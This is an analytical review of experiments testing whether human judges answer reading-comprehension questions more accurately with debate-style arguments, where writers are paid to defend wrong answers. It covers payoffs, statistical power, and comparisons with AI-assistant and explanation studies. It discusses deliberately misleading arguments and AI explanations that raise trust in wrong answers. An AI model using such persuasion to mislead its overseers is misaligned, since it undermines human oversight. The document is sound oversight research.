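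Christiano, replying to the same post, strongly suspected that such debates could handle these questions, though they might have to become quite complicated. If they could not, he thought that would be significant evidence about debate or the nature of human reasoning. So he and Bowman could treat the April result as minor and still care a good deal about the next one.

Bowman also mentioned a more modest standard, which is that every debate ends in either the right answer or a draw. The group accepted that debate would fail on at least some questions, and wanted to know whether it would still meet this standard. The single-turn study could not test this because its judges could not declare a draw. They had to pick one of the two answers, and a blank answer counted as a mistake.

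## Adding counter-arguments and the option to abstain

For the follow-up, the New York group kept the questions, opening arguments and snippets from the single-turn study and paid new writers to rebut the arguments. They also gave judges more time and let them decline to answer. Bowman described the study as a quick test of whether bigger experiments with full debates were likely to work on this task. It appeared at a workshop on machine learning safety at the NeurIPS conference. Its statistics seem to come from only 13 judges.

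### Writing the rebuttals

Parrish and colleagues again advertised on Upwork, received 32 applications and invited 15 people to a paid trial. Fourteen completed it by writing 15 counter-arguments about one passage. Two graders scored each counter-argument from 1 to 5 on how convincing it was, how much its snippets helped, and how clearly it addressed the opposing argument. To get full marks on the last criterion, a writer had to point out a specific fault and give evidence for it. The team hired the best scorers, all of whom averaged at least 3.3. The number hired is ten in the paper's main text and 12 in its appendix.

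Each writer worked on sets of six passages, with 10 to 14 questions per passage. They saw the full passage, both answers, and the opening argument and snippets for each answer. Their task was to rebut one of the two arguments directly, rather than make a new case for the other answer. Adding new snippets was optional.

Writers earned $18 per passage plus bonuses. Three judges considered each question, and a writer earned $0.20 for each judge who chose a right answer the writer had defended, or $0.75 for each who chose a wrong one. A writer defending a wrong answer also earned $0.75 for each judge who abstained, so confusing a judge paid as well as persuading one. This makes the test harder for debate. It is also slightly at odds with Bowman's hope that debates would end in either the right answer or a draw, since the dishonest writer earned as much from a draw as from a win.

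The writers' bonuses depended on the verdicts pilot judges gave after looking at the passage, so a misleading rebuttal had to remain convincing after some checking. The writers worked in two rounds, and between rounds they could see how many of the three judges had sided with them on each question.

The second turn let each side expose faults in the other's opening argument, but it also gave the judge two rebuttals that nobody had challenged. In the debate about the alien ship, for example, the honest side had no turn left to dispute the claim that the ship was a trap.

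### Two verdicts on each question

The researchers also recruited the judges more carefully than in the first study. They received 144 applications, each with a persuasive story about the applicant's favourite fruit and a short paragraph on whether logic or evidence is more helpful in assessing an argument. They rated 56 applicants as strong and hired the 32 with the most relevant work experience, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. All 32 judged questions in the pilot, and the 16 who were most accurate once they could see the passage went on to the main experiment.

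Careless reading is therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, the selection favoured people who are good at finding things in a text, and they probably need a debater's help least.

In the main experiment, a judge first saw only the question and the two answers. When the judge started the timer, the passage and snippets appeared, along with the opening arguments in the argument condition. The judge had up to five minutes to give a verdict, a limit based on reading times in the pilot. Judges in the argument condition then saw the counter-arguments and had up to five more minutes to give a second verdict. Judges in the snippet condition also gave two verdicts but saw no arguments or counter-arguments.

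Judges gave each verdict on a seven-position slider, with three levels of confidence for each answer. The slider started in the middle position, which meant abstaining. After the second verdict, judges learned how large a bonus they had earned on the question.

The bonuses followed one of two payoff schemes. The researchers designed the simple scheme so that a judge who was less than 60 percent sure would do better to abstain. Judges were more confident than expected, so the researchers introduced a stricter scheme meant to raise that threshold to 75 percent. They told the judges about the change and reminded them that abstaining was far better than being wrong.

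### Accuracy with and without arguments

The first three columns of percentages below come from Parrish and colleagues. The last column shows the share of verdicts that were correct, excluding abstentions.

| Payoffs | Verdict | Condition | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Abstained (%) | Correct without abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | First | Snippet | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 81.4 |
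| Simple | First | Argument | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 | 78.1 |
| Simple | Second | Snippet | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81.0 |
| Simple | Second | Argument | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 77.7 |
| Stricter | First | Snippet | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 82.2 |
| Stricter | First | Argument | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 82.0 |
| Stricter | Second | Snippet | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83.0 |
| Stricter | Second | Argument | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 82.9 |

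Under the simple payoffs, judges who read arguments were right less often and wrong more often than judges who saw only snippets. With abstentions left out, they were about 3.3 points less accurate, both before and after the counter-arguments. Under the stricter payoffs, the two groups' verdicts were almost equally accurate.

The change in accuracy between the two verdicts is the clearest measure of the rebuttals' effect. In the argument condition, accuracy fell by 0.4 points under the simple payoffs and rose by 0.9 points under the stricter ones. In the snippet condition, which had no rebuttals, it fell by 0.4 points and rose by 0.8. The small improvement under the stricter payoffs therefore probably came from a second look at the question, and the counter-arguments seem to have added nothing. After the single-turn study, the researchers had suspected that the arguments failed because the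 writers could not point out each other's mistakes, but letting them do so once made no visible difference here.

Leaving out abstentions makes the arguments look slightly better under the stricter payoffs, because judges who read them also abstained more. As a share of all questions, their second verdicts were right 2.0 percentage points less often than those of judges with snippets, and wrong 0.4 points less often. When an abstention scores zero, the argument condition is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about five times the reward for a right one, or closer to seven times for the first verdicts. The 0.4-point difference is also too small to rely on.

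Judges with snippets were right on 81 to 83 percent of the questions they answered, compared with about 89 percent for careful readers of the hard questions. That left less room for improvement than in the first study, too little for a very large benefit from the arguments but enough for a gain of five points.

### What the statistical test could detect

The researchers tested these differences with a 2 × 2 × 2 repeated-measures analysis of variance. It had three factors with two settings each: whether the judge saw arguments, whether the verdict was the first or the second, and which payoffs applied. "Repeated-measures" means that the same judges appear in all eight combinations, so each judge is compared with themselves and differences in general ability matter less.

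A main effect is the average difference one factor makes across all settings of the others. For example, arguments would have a main effect if judges were consistently less accurate with them than without them. An interaction means that one factor's effect depends on another, as it would if arguments lowered accuracy under the simple payoffs but not under the stricter ones. The test compares the size of each effect with how much it varies from judge to judge. A small average difference can therefore be significant if nearly every judge gets slightly worse, while a larger one may not be if half the judges get better and half get worse.

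With abstentions removed, Parrish and colleagues found no significant main effects or interactions. When they counted abstentions as wrong answers, the payoffs had a significant effect, but only because judges abstained more under the stricter ones. When they analysed the full seven-point scale, again only the payoffs had a significant effect (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01). The F value is the ratio of the variation due to a factor to the unexplained variation, so 13.2 indicates a clear effect. In this kind of design, the 12 is one less than the number of people analysed, which suggests 13 judges. The paper does not explain why this differs from the 16 who went on to the main task.

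Thirteen judges is a small sample. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculated how many people such studies need to detect an effect of 0.4, which means that the average difference between two conditions is 0.4 times the standard deviation of individual people's differences. This is a typical size in psychology, and about two thirds of people would show an effect in the expected direction. A study with ten people would detect it only 24 percent of the time, and a study needs 52 people to detect it 80 percent of the time. By the usual formula, 13 judges give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.85, a size at which roughly four judges in five would show it.

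The number of judges is not the whole story. As Brysbaert explains, researchers can make up for a small group by collecting many observations from each person, because each person's score is then less noisy. The paper does not give the number of judgments, but an example shows roughly what was possible. Suppose each of the 13 judges answered 100 questions with arguments and 100 without, and got 80 percent right. Luck alone would give the difference between a judge's two scores a standard deviation of

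√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. Averaged over 13 judges, the standard error is 5.7 / √13, or about 1.6 points, and the 95 percent margin for so small a group is about 2.18 times that, or 3.4 points. If the arguments also helped some judges and hurt others, the margin would be wider.

On these assumptions, the observed loss of 3.3 points just misses significance, and the study had a good chance of detecting a true gain only if it was about five points or more. The single-turn study had a similar chance of detecting a gain of about two to three points. The follow-up tested a richer kind of debate, but it probably gives weaker evidence on whether arguments help at all.

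A small study also can't easily show that there is no effect. Brysbaert calculates that it takes about 215 people to show that a difference between two conditions is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. A non-significant result from 13 judges falls far short of that. The best evidence in the paper against a useful benefit is that none of the four comparisons favours the arguments.

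*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that underpowered experiments are common in natural language processing research, and warns that they miss real improvements and exaggerate the ones that reach significance.

### When it paid to abstain

A judge's bonus depended on the slider's position and which answer was right. Parrish and colleagues used the following amounts, in dollars.

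| Payoffs | Right, fully confident | Right, moderately | Right, slightly | Abstain | Wrong, slightly | Wrong, moderately | Wrong, fully confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| Stricter | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.55 |

Let p be the probability that the answer a judge favours is right. Under the simple payoffs, moving the slider one step towards that answer earns an average of

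0.30p − 0.05(1 − p) = 0.35p − 0.05

dollars, and abstaining earns 0.15. The two are equal when p = 0.20 / 0.35, or about 57 percent. Under the stricter payoffs, one step earns

0.35p − 0.17(1 − p) = 0.52p − 0.17

and abstaining earns 0.20, so the break-even point is 0.37 / 0.52, or about 71 percent. The same method gives the points at which it pays to move the slider further.

| Best choice | Simple payoffs | Stricter payoffs |
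|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Less than 57.1% sure | Less than 71.2% sure |
| Slightly confident | 57.1% to 62.5% | 71.2% to 76.2% |
| Moderately confident | 62.5% to 66.7% | 76.2% to 81.5% |
| Fully confident | More than 66.7% | More than 81.5% |

The paper states thresholds of 60 and 75 percent for answering at all, and 70 and 85 percent for full confidence, all of which are about three or four points too high. The researchers probably calculated expected bonuses in steps of five percentage points and reported the first step at which the bolder choice pays more. The discrepancy is too small to affect the interpretation of the results.

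A bigger weakness of the simple payoffs was that judges lost little by ignoring them. Someone with no idea which answer was right would earn 15 cents by abstaining and an average of 12.5 cents by guessing with slight confidence. Many people would give up 2.5 cents to guess. Under the stricter payoffs, the same guess cost 11 cents on average, which helps explain why abstentions rose from about 7 percent to more than 20 percent.

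However, the stricter payoffs did little to reward judges for reporting how confident they were. A judge who was 80 percent sure could expect about 25 cents at any of the three confidence levels. Judges therefore had a clear incentive to distinguish between answering and abstaining, but little incentive to distinguish between moderate and full confidence. Michael and colleagues later asked judges for probabilities instead.

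Neither scheme was strict enough to test whether debates can end in only right answers and draws. Even under the stricter payoffs, judges who had read both turns were wrong on 13.3 percent of the questions, or about one in six of those they answered. This is unsurprising, because the payoffs rewarded them for answering when they were only 72 percent sure. To make abstaining worthwhile for judges less than 95 percent sure, with the other amounts unchanged, the researchers would have had to charge $2.65 for a wrong answer given with slight confidence, and more for wrong answers given with greater confidence. Such a penalty would have been hard to impose on freelancers who could earn at most 45 cents per verdict.

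A later study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, instead collected each judge's confidence and then discarded the least confident verdicts, which allowed every possible threshold to be tried on the same data. At every threshold, debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who may be arguing for the wrong answer. The two-turn study did not compare debate with a single expert. Its baseline, which gave judges quotations from both sides and time with the story, is harder to beat than consultancy.

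### Confident mistakes and the reluctance to abstain

Under the simple payoffs, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right than judges who saw only snippets. This is the study's most worrying pattern, since anyone who relies on a judge's confidence would be misled more often. Under the stricter payoffs, judges who read arguments were slightly less likely to be either confidently right or confidently wrong. Arguments had no significant effect on the seven-point scale under either scheme, so both patterns may be due to chance.

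Judges abstained slightly less often with arguments than without them under the simple payoffs, but slightly more often under the stricter ones. Two fluent arguments may make people feel able to decide, until a reminder of the penalty for mistakes makes them notice that they can't.

The main table gives some support to this. With arguments, the share of correct second verdicts fell by 7.5 points when the payoffs became stricter, and the share of incorrect ones fell by 7.4. If the two sets of questions were equally hard, the answers that judges gave up were right only about half the time, so they lost nothing by abstaining. With snippets, the falls were 8.1 and 3.8 points, so about two thirds of the abandoned answers would have been right. For first verdicts, 63 percent of the abandoned answers would have been right with arguments and 77 percent with snippets. Judges with arguments may therefore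 have had more wrong answers to give up, and the stricter payoffs removed many of them.

This comparison needs some caution because the researchers did not assign the payoffs at random. They introduced the stricter payoffs later, when the judges had more practice and had received feedback on their accuracy, along with a message about the importance of abstaining. Any of these differences could have changed how the judges answered, and the study cannot separate their effects from that of the payoffs.

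Judges had been reluctant to abstain for reasons besides money. After the pilot, Parrish and colleagues offered the judges $5 to complete a survey, and 28 of the 32 replied. Several wrote that they avoided abstaining because they did not like to seem indecisive, or because they thought their job was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. They may also have worried about losing the work. The researchers therefore told them that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task and that nobody would be disqualified for abstaining often.

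These answers matter for any use of debate that lets a judge declare a draw. If judges see a draw as a personal failure, they will settle debates that they should leave open, and a dishonest debater can win by sounding only slightly better. By 2023 the option to abstain was part of the group's standard plan. Bowman described a procedure in which the judge could decline to settle a debate if neither side made a compelling case.

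### Whether better writing would have helped

Poor arguments are an obvious possible explanation for the result. The researchers rated the writing in both the opening arguments and the counter-arguments for four passages, with two people independently scoring each item out of 10.

| | Average rating | Average difference between the two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the right answer | 7.5 | 1.5 |
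| Argument for the wrong answer | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Counter-argument for the right answer | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| Counter-argument for the wrong answer | 7.1 | 1.8 |

The raters also checked whether the counter-arguments were rebuttals. The bonuses depended only on which answer a judge chose, so a writer could have defeated the purpose of the study by ignoring the opposing argument and writing a better version of their own side's opening. But 90 percent of the counter-arguments for right answers and 85 percent of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the opposing argument.

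These figures are good evidence that the writers did their job, but they do not show that the arguments were convincing. Since the raters compared each text only with the best case for the same answer, an excellent defence of a hopeless answer could score 9. Parrish and colleagues chose this standard because otherwise the wrong answers would have scored badly just for being wrong. If the evidence for a right answer is hard to put into a short text, the best possible argument would also get a high rating, even though it may leave the judge undecided.

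The raters were the study's authors and knew the passages. They could see at once whether a quotation was out of context, whereas a judge would have had to look it up. This made it hard for them to assess how an argument would seem to someone who did not know the story.

Raters scored honest opening arguments only 0.3 points higher than dishonest ones, but scored honest counter-arguments 0.8 points higher. If this reflects a real difference in quality, rebuttal did favour the honest side, as supporters of debate would hope, but the judges did not benefit. They may have been unable to recognise the better rebuttal, or may have already found the answer on their own. The researchers offer a more ordinary explanation, which is that there are more ways to mislead than to be accurate, so a rater will more often think of a different argument for a wrong answer and mark the writer down. The raters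 also disagreed most about the dishonest counter-arguments.

Bad writing is unlikely to have caused the failure. More skilled debaters might have done better, but the arguments in this sample were already fairly close to the best that experienced readers could think of within the format.

### Whether arguments do harm

Parrish and colleagues conclude that debate may reduce accuracy on multiple-choice reading questions, particularly when judges have little incentive to abstain. They suggest that arguments may be more harmful when the stakes are low and have no effect when the stakes are higher. They acknowledge that the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

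There is some reason to take the possibility of harm seriously. In the much larger single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues also found accuracy about two to three points lower with arguments than with snippets alone, even though the judges came from a different platform and worked under very different time limits. But the follow-up reused the opening arguments from the first study, so it replicates the result only with new judges. If those 14 writers happened to be unusually good at defending wrong answers, both studies would show it. The loss of 3.3 points on both verdicts in the follow-up is also one finding rather than two, because the same people judged the same questions.

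Arguments could do a little harm even if neither side has an advantage, because a judge who is usually right has more to lose than to gain from a random influence. Suppose a judge with snippets is right 81 percent of the time, and the arguments replace the judge's own view with a coin toss on one question in ten. Accuracy falls to 0.9 × 81 + 0.1 × 50, or about 78 percent, which happens to match the observed figure under the simple payoffs.

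People respond to features of an argument that have little to do with its truth. In the survey after the pilot, several judges reported choosing the answer with the more detailed argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this on 369 people who read debates between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include logical fallacies or lean on an early impression. The rewrites moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one language model, so ordinary arguments would probably have a smaller effect, but even a fraction of the measured effect could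 produce a loss as large as the one seen in 2022.

Other experiments count against any general claim that debate harms human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 63.2 percent of the time before a debate and 70.1 percent afterwards. Carro and colleagues had people judge statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate with three turns per side. The low starting point was partly deliberate, since about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Both studies compared judgments after a debate with what people already believed. The judges in the 2022 studies had quotations chosen by both sides and some time with the source, and a debate can distract people who have that evidence even if it helps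 people who would otherwise be guessing.

The suggestion that the harm depends on the stakes is weaker still. It rests on a loss of about three points under one set of payoffs and none under the other. In *Interaction effect*, Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues (2022) describe this kind of inference as a frequent mistake in neuroscience, where researchers find a difference in one group but not another and conclude that the groups differ, without a significant interaction to support it. The two-turn study tested for this interaction and did not find one. Brysbaert calculates that it takes about 110 people to detect a typical effect that is present in one setting and absent in the other, more than eight times as many as the study seems to have had.

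"Higher stakes" is also a misleading description of the stricter payoffs, because they put less money at stake. A judge could lose at most 55 cents on one verdict, compared with 60 cents under the simple payoffs, and could win at most 45 cents instead of 60. The stricter payoffs did make abstaining more attractive relative to answering. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI system's medical advice faces high stakes in a quite different sense, and this experiment gives little indication of how arguments would affect such a decision.

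Bowman was more restrained when he announced the result in a comment on his earlier post, calling it negative without mentioning harm. He wrote that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, though not on this task or with such tight limits on time and discussion. Both studies are compatible with these particular arguments slightly reducing the accuracy of readers who already had the quotations. The larger single-turn study makes it unlikely that the opening arguments helped much, but the follow-up is too small to rule out that the rebuttals raised or lowered accuracy by a few points.

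## What judges could learn without the arguments

Judges in the snippet condition saw no arguments, but they did see the lines two writers had picked to support the two answers. If those lines and a quick look at the story were enough to answer most of the questions that a hurried reader could answer at all, the arguments could add little. The null results would then be due to a strong baseline rather than a weakness in debate itself.

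### What the quotations contained

In the single-turn study, the quotations for both answers totaled at most about 200 words from a 5,000-word story. A hurried reader's main difficulty is knowing which passages to read, and the writers had already picked them out. The quotations were clickable, so judges could quickly check the context. It is not surprising that the quotations without the arguments raised accuracy by five to eight points over the story alone.

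The quotations came from both sides, which makes them more informative than a list of relevant lines. A writer paid to defend a false answer will quote the best support available. If that support is weak, a judge can count that against the answer without reading any argument. Some judges seem to have done this. After the pilot for the two-turn study, many told Parrish and colleagues that they relied on the snippets, more to rule an answer out than to rule one in.

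In this sense the snippet condition was already a simple debate. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the two debaters revealed pixels instead of arguing in words, so the judge saw only the evidence that opposing sides had picked. The snippet condition is closer to that experiment than the argument condition is, although the writers in 2022 worked separately and could not respond to each other's choices. Parrish and colleagues did not test quotations picked by a neutral reader or a search program. Those might have helped just as much, so we don't know whether it mattered that the writers were on opposing sides.

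Judges also never saw the arguments without the snippets, so it is hard to tell whether the arguments were useless or merely redundant. The overlap was certainly large. The argument about Si Pond's awe of the Kudos Room, for example, mostly paraphrases its quotations. A judge who had the question, the answer and the quotations could often have reconstructed the argument. Some arguments added more, such as the honest writer's point that *The Snare* never mentions bounty hunters. Such points would visibly affect average accuracy only if they were fairly common and judges believed them.

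### Which parts judges used

After the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues offered a paid survey to the 102 judges who had completed at least ten tasks in every condition, and 91 replied. Judges who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not, whether or not they were shown arguments. In the argument condition, judges who said they read the arguments did about as well as those who said they ignored them.

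Reading the snippets went with higher accuracy and reading the arguments did not, which is some evidence that the snippets were the useful part. Judges were not randomly assigned to read either one, so the snippet readers may have been more careful people. But careful people should also be more likely to read the arguments. The evidence would be weaker if the most careful judges learned to skip the arguments.

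Of the 91 judges, 51 said they chose to use the arguments, and 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading. The researchers could not classify the other 19 answers. Parrish and colleagues suggest that a judge who has fallen for a convincing falsehood may start to doubt their own intuitions and rely only on text copied from the story. They considered general mistrust logical and perhaps desirable, but they had not meant judges to stop reading the arguments.

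Judges who mistrusted the arguments enough to ignore them were effectively in the snippet condition, which could dilute any measured benefit, but too little to matter much. If a quarter of judges ignored the arguments and the rest gained four points from them, the average would still rise by three points, which the single-turn study would probably have detected. Mistrustful judges were also as accurate as the others.

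The arguments influenced judges partly through their length. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer. Each extra snippet added 4.2 points when judges also saw the arguments and 2.8 points when they did not. Parrish and colleagues measured these effects against how often judges picked the same answer with only the story, so they do not just reflect some answers being more plausible than others.

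An argument of 85 words would gain about five points over an argument half its length, and an argument with three snippets would gain six to eight points over an argument with one. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so favouring longer arguments was as likely to mislead a judge as to help. The number of snippets is a more reasonable guide, because a story may contain more evidence for a true answer, but the limit of three snippets made it less informative.

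### Whether judges ran out of time

Ninety seconds seems very little for two arguments, up to six quotations and a long story. While the writers were still at work, Parrish and colleagues had tried other limits with the separate group of judges whose verdicts determined the writers' bonuses. These judges had 60 seconds in the first round. Several said they could not read the arguments in that time, so in the second round the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half the questions. In the third, they allowed 90 seconds for half and 120 for the rest.

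The extra time made almost no difference. Accuracy rose slightly, mostly for judges who had only the story, and people tended to do slightly worse with 120 seconds than with 90. Comparisons across rounds are hard to interpret because the judges gained practice and the writers received feedback on which arguments had worked. Even so, if judges had badly needed another half-minute to use the arguments, some sign of it should have appeared.

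In the main experiment, most judges did not use all their time. The median judgment took 69 seconds with only the story, 54 seconds with snippets and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. Someone who reads a 5,000-word story in 15 to 30 minutes reads about 170 to 330 words a minute, and would need 30 to 60 seconds to read two full-length arguments. Adding arguments to the snippets lengthened the median judgment by only three seconds, so judges must have either skimmed the arguments or read them and spent less time on the snippets and the story. If they read the arguments in full, the arguments distracted them from better evidence, which would help explain why accuracy fell slightly.

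Judges were also paid by the task, so they had a reason to submit an answer as soon as they felt fairly sure. A longer limit does little to help someone who already stops with half a minute left. Parrish and colleagues acknowledged that 120 seconds might still be too short, and that judges may have rushed as much as they did with 60.

Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate than faster ones. This is weak evidence about the value of time, because it compares different people. A slow reader may need 80 seconds to learn what a fast reader learns in 50. To find out whether more time helps, the researchers would have had to vary the time limit at random for the same judges and make sure they used the time they were given.

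Parrish and colleagues based the time limit for the two-turn study on how long judges took in a pilot. These judges first read the arguments or snippets without the story and with no time limit. The 16 who went on to the main experiment took a median of 73 seconds on the first verdict, 56 on the second and 117 on the third, for which they could consult the story. A quarter of the first verdicts took more than 101 seconds, and a quarter of the third verdicts took more than 195. The researchers added these two figures to get 296 seconds and rounded up to five minutes.

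This was enough time for most people to read everything the writers had produced, and accuracy still did not improve. A shortage of reading time is therefore unlikely to explain the second result, as far as so small a study can show. But the time limit restricts how much of the story a judge can search, as well as how much of the debate they can absorb. A looser limit gives judges more time to consider the arguments, but it also makes them need the arguments less, because they can search more of the story themselves.

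The solution is to give judges plenty of time with the debate and little or no access to the story, as the group did in 2023. The pilot had already done this for the judges' first two verdicts. Parrish and colleagues published how long those verdicts took but not how accurate they were. The accuracy figures would have been the closest thing in either study to a test of arguments on judges who could not look up the answer.

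### Questioning an assistant about the same stories

In November 2022, a month after the two-turn paper, Bowman and colleagues reported a much more encouraging result on questions from QuALITY. Participants had five minutes per question, with the story on the screen, and could chat freely about it with an AI assistant. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model trained to be helpful in conversation. It received the story at the start of the chat, but participants had to type in anything they wanted it to know about the question.

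| Who answered | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| People alone | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 59.2 |
| Assistant alone, choosing the best of 20 chains of reasoning | 66.9 |
| People with the assistant | 76.8 |
| People with the assistant, combined vote | 86.0 |

The figures for people come from four participants, each of whom answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues excluded the data of a fifth, who got 89 percent right unaided. They could not entirely rule out cheating but thought this person was an unusually talented speed-reader. They reasoned that the experiment needs people who lack something the model can supply, and that someone who can get through the story in five minutes does not lack it. Including the fifth participant would have raised the unaided average to about 57 percent. The researchers acknowledged that leaving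 out such people makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant is no help.

The group had only four people, but the 28-point gain is too large to be explained by chance differences in the questions they received. Even if all four had always given the same answer, so that each set of 100 questions supplied only 100 independent results, the margin of error on the gain would be about 13 points. The ten-point lead over the assistant's best score is less certain, because its margin of error under the same assumption is about eight points.

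The participants' notes suggest that much of the benefit came from finding quotations. One wrote that the most reliable strategy was to ask a question and then request a passage from the story that contained the answer. Participants could then search for the quoted words to check that they were real. Even when the assistant paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that they could look up. They found it less helpful on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent details or make too much of weak hints. So the participants did something similar to the judges in the snippet condition, except that they could ask for another quotation when the first did not answer the question.

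These results do not show that conversation works on these stories and debate does not, because the assistant, though it made many errors, had not been told to defend a wrong answer. A person who asks an honest but unreliable assistant for a quotation will often get the right one, whereas a debater defending a falsehood would pick lines that mislead. The baseline was also easier to beat. Bowman and colleagues compared assisted people with people who had only the story, and both snippets and arguments improved on that baseline in the single-turn study too.

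The raw percentages are also hard to compare because Bowman and colleagues kept all four answer options, while the single-turn study used two. If people either know the answer or guess at random, Bowman's participants knew about 31 percent of the answers alone and 69 percent with the assistant, while the single-turn judges knew about 35 percent with only the story and 46 percent with snippets. Results with the assistant were still much better, but its users had more than three times as much time, and their questions were a random sample of QuALITY rather than a selection with strong distractors.

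The assistant did not make people reliable either. The group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99 percent on 89 of the 100 questions, but 12 percent of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues regarded the method as a simple starting point and did not consider it safe for important decisions.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed transcripts from the original experiment and from a replication with a stronger model, and raised the possibility that participants had not been evaluating the assistant's answers at all. Half of the original experiment had used exam questions on subjects such as law and history instead of stories. On those questions, people who exchanged more messages with the assistant were less often right. This fits with people answering for themselves when they knew the subject and otherwise accepting what the model said.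 That strategy would stop providing any oversight once the model knew more than its users about everything. There was no such pattern on QuALITY, where the strategy would have been of little use because nobody could know a story in advance.

### Explanations compared with evidence

Researchers who study how people work with AI systems had for some time been asking a similar question, whether explanations help users tell a system's good advice from its bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran one of the larger tests, with 1,626 people, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that blindly trusting it would not improve their accuracy. People did better with the AI's recommendation and a confidence score than they did alone, but adding explanations brought no significant further gain on any of the three tasks.

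One task used 20 logic questions like those on the American law school admission test. In one version, participants read a short expert-written case for each of the AI's top two answers, which is close to a single-turn debate. This worked no better than showing a case for the top answer alone. On these questions and on one of two sets of product reviews, explaining only the top answer made people more likely to go along with the AI when it was wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that chatbots' explanations likewise increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, and made people less likely to ask a follow-up question.

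Neither finding shows how explanations compare with evidence. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to check claims that other people had written to be deceptively hard to verify. One group saw only the claim. The other groups also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT, explanations for both answers, or the paragraphs with one explanation. The table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict and when it didn't.

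| What people saw | ChatGPT right (%) | ChatGPT wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79 | 54 |
| One explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Explanations for both answers | 73 | 56 |
| Paragraphs and one explanation | 87 | 43 |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with one explanation as with the retrieved paragraphs (74 and 73 percent), and the explanation took a minute to read instead of two and a half. But in the roughly one-fifth of cases where ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with only the claim. Showing explanations for both answers largely prevented this, but it also removed much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right.

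Si and colleagues compare the two-sided explanations to single-turn debate. ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78 percent of the claims, which implies that people who read both sides were right about 69 percent of the time. That is about ten points better than people who saw only the claim and about four points worse than people who had the paragraphs. A debate can evidently help someone who would otherwise be guessing and still be no better than the source material. The ten-point gain may overstate the benefit of debate, though, because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the side it was given, and people mentioned in about a quarter of their comments that both explanations had reached the same answer. With only 16 people per group, the study could also have missed a difference of several points in either direction.

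A larger experiment at Google DeepMind came closer to the comparison the New York group had made. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Participants could search the web themselves, so they had access to sources, like the 2022 judges. The main results cover 280 sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict. People working alone were right 69.3 percent of the time. When they also saw the fact-checker's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, they were right 73.3 percent of the time, a significant improvement.

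In another condition, participants saw two complete reports from the fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Each report included search results, quotations and reasoning, so together they formed a single-turn debate with evidence. Participants did significantly worse with this debate than with evidence alone, and no better than with no help. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the model to argue both sides. The debate was also twice as long as the next longest form of help, so participants may have given up on it. Something similar may have happened in the single-turn study, where judges' median times hardly rose when they had two more arguments to read.

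The advantage of evidence also faded when Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practised participants. Accuracy without help on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult ones. Showing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made participants less accurate. The hand-picked judges in the two-turn study may likewise have had little to gain from help and more to lose from a misleading explanation.

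An explanation can also discourage people from looking at the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports an experiment in which people judged claims with advice from an AI system and could open the underlying evidence at any time. They relied on the evidence in every condition, but opened it less often when the system also gave an explanation in plain language. They went back to it mainly when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. A skilled debater's argument is designed not to seem flawed, so judges would probably be least likely to check the evidence when they most need to.

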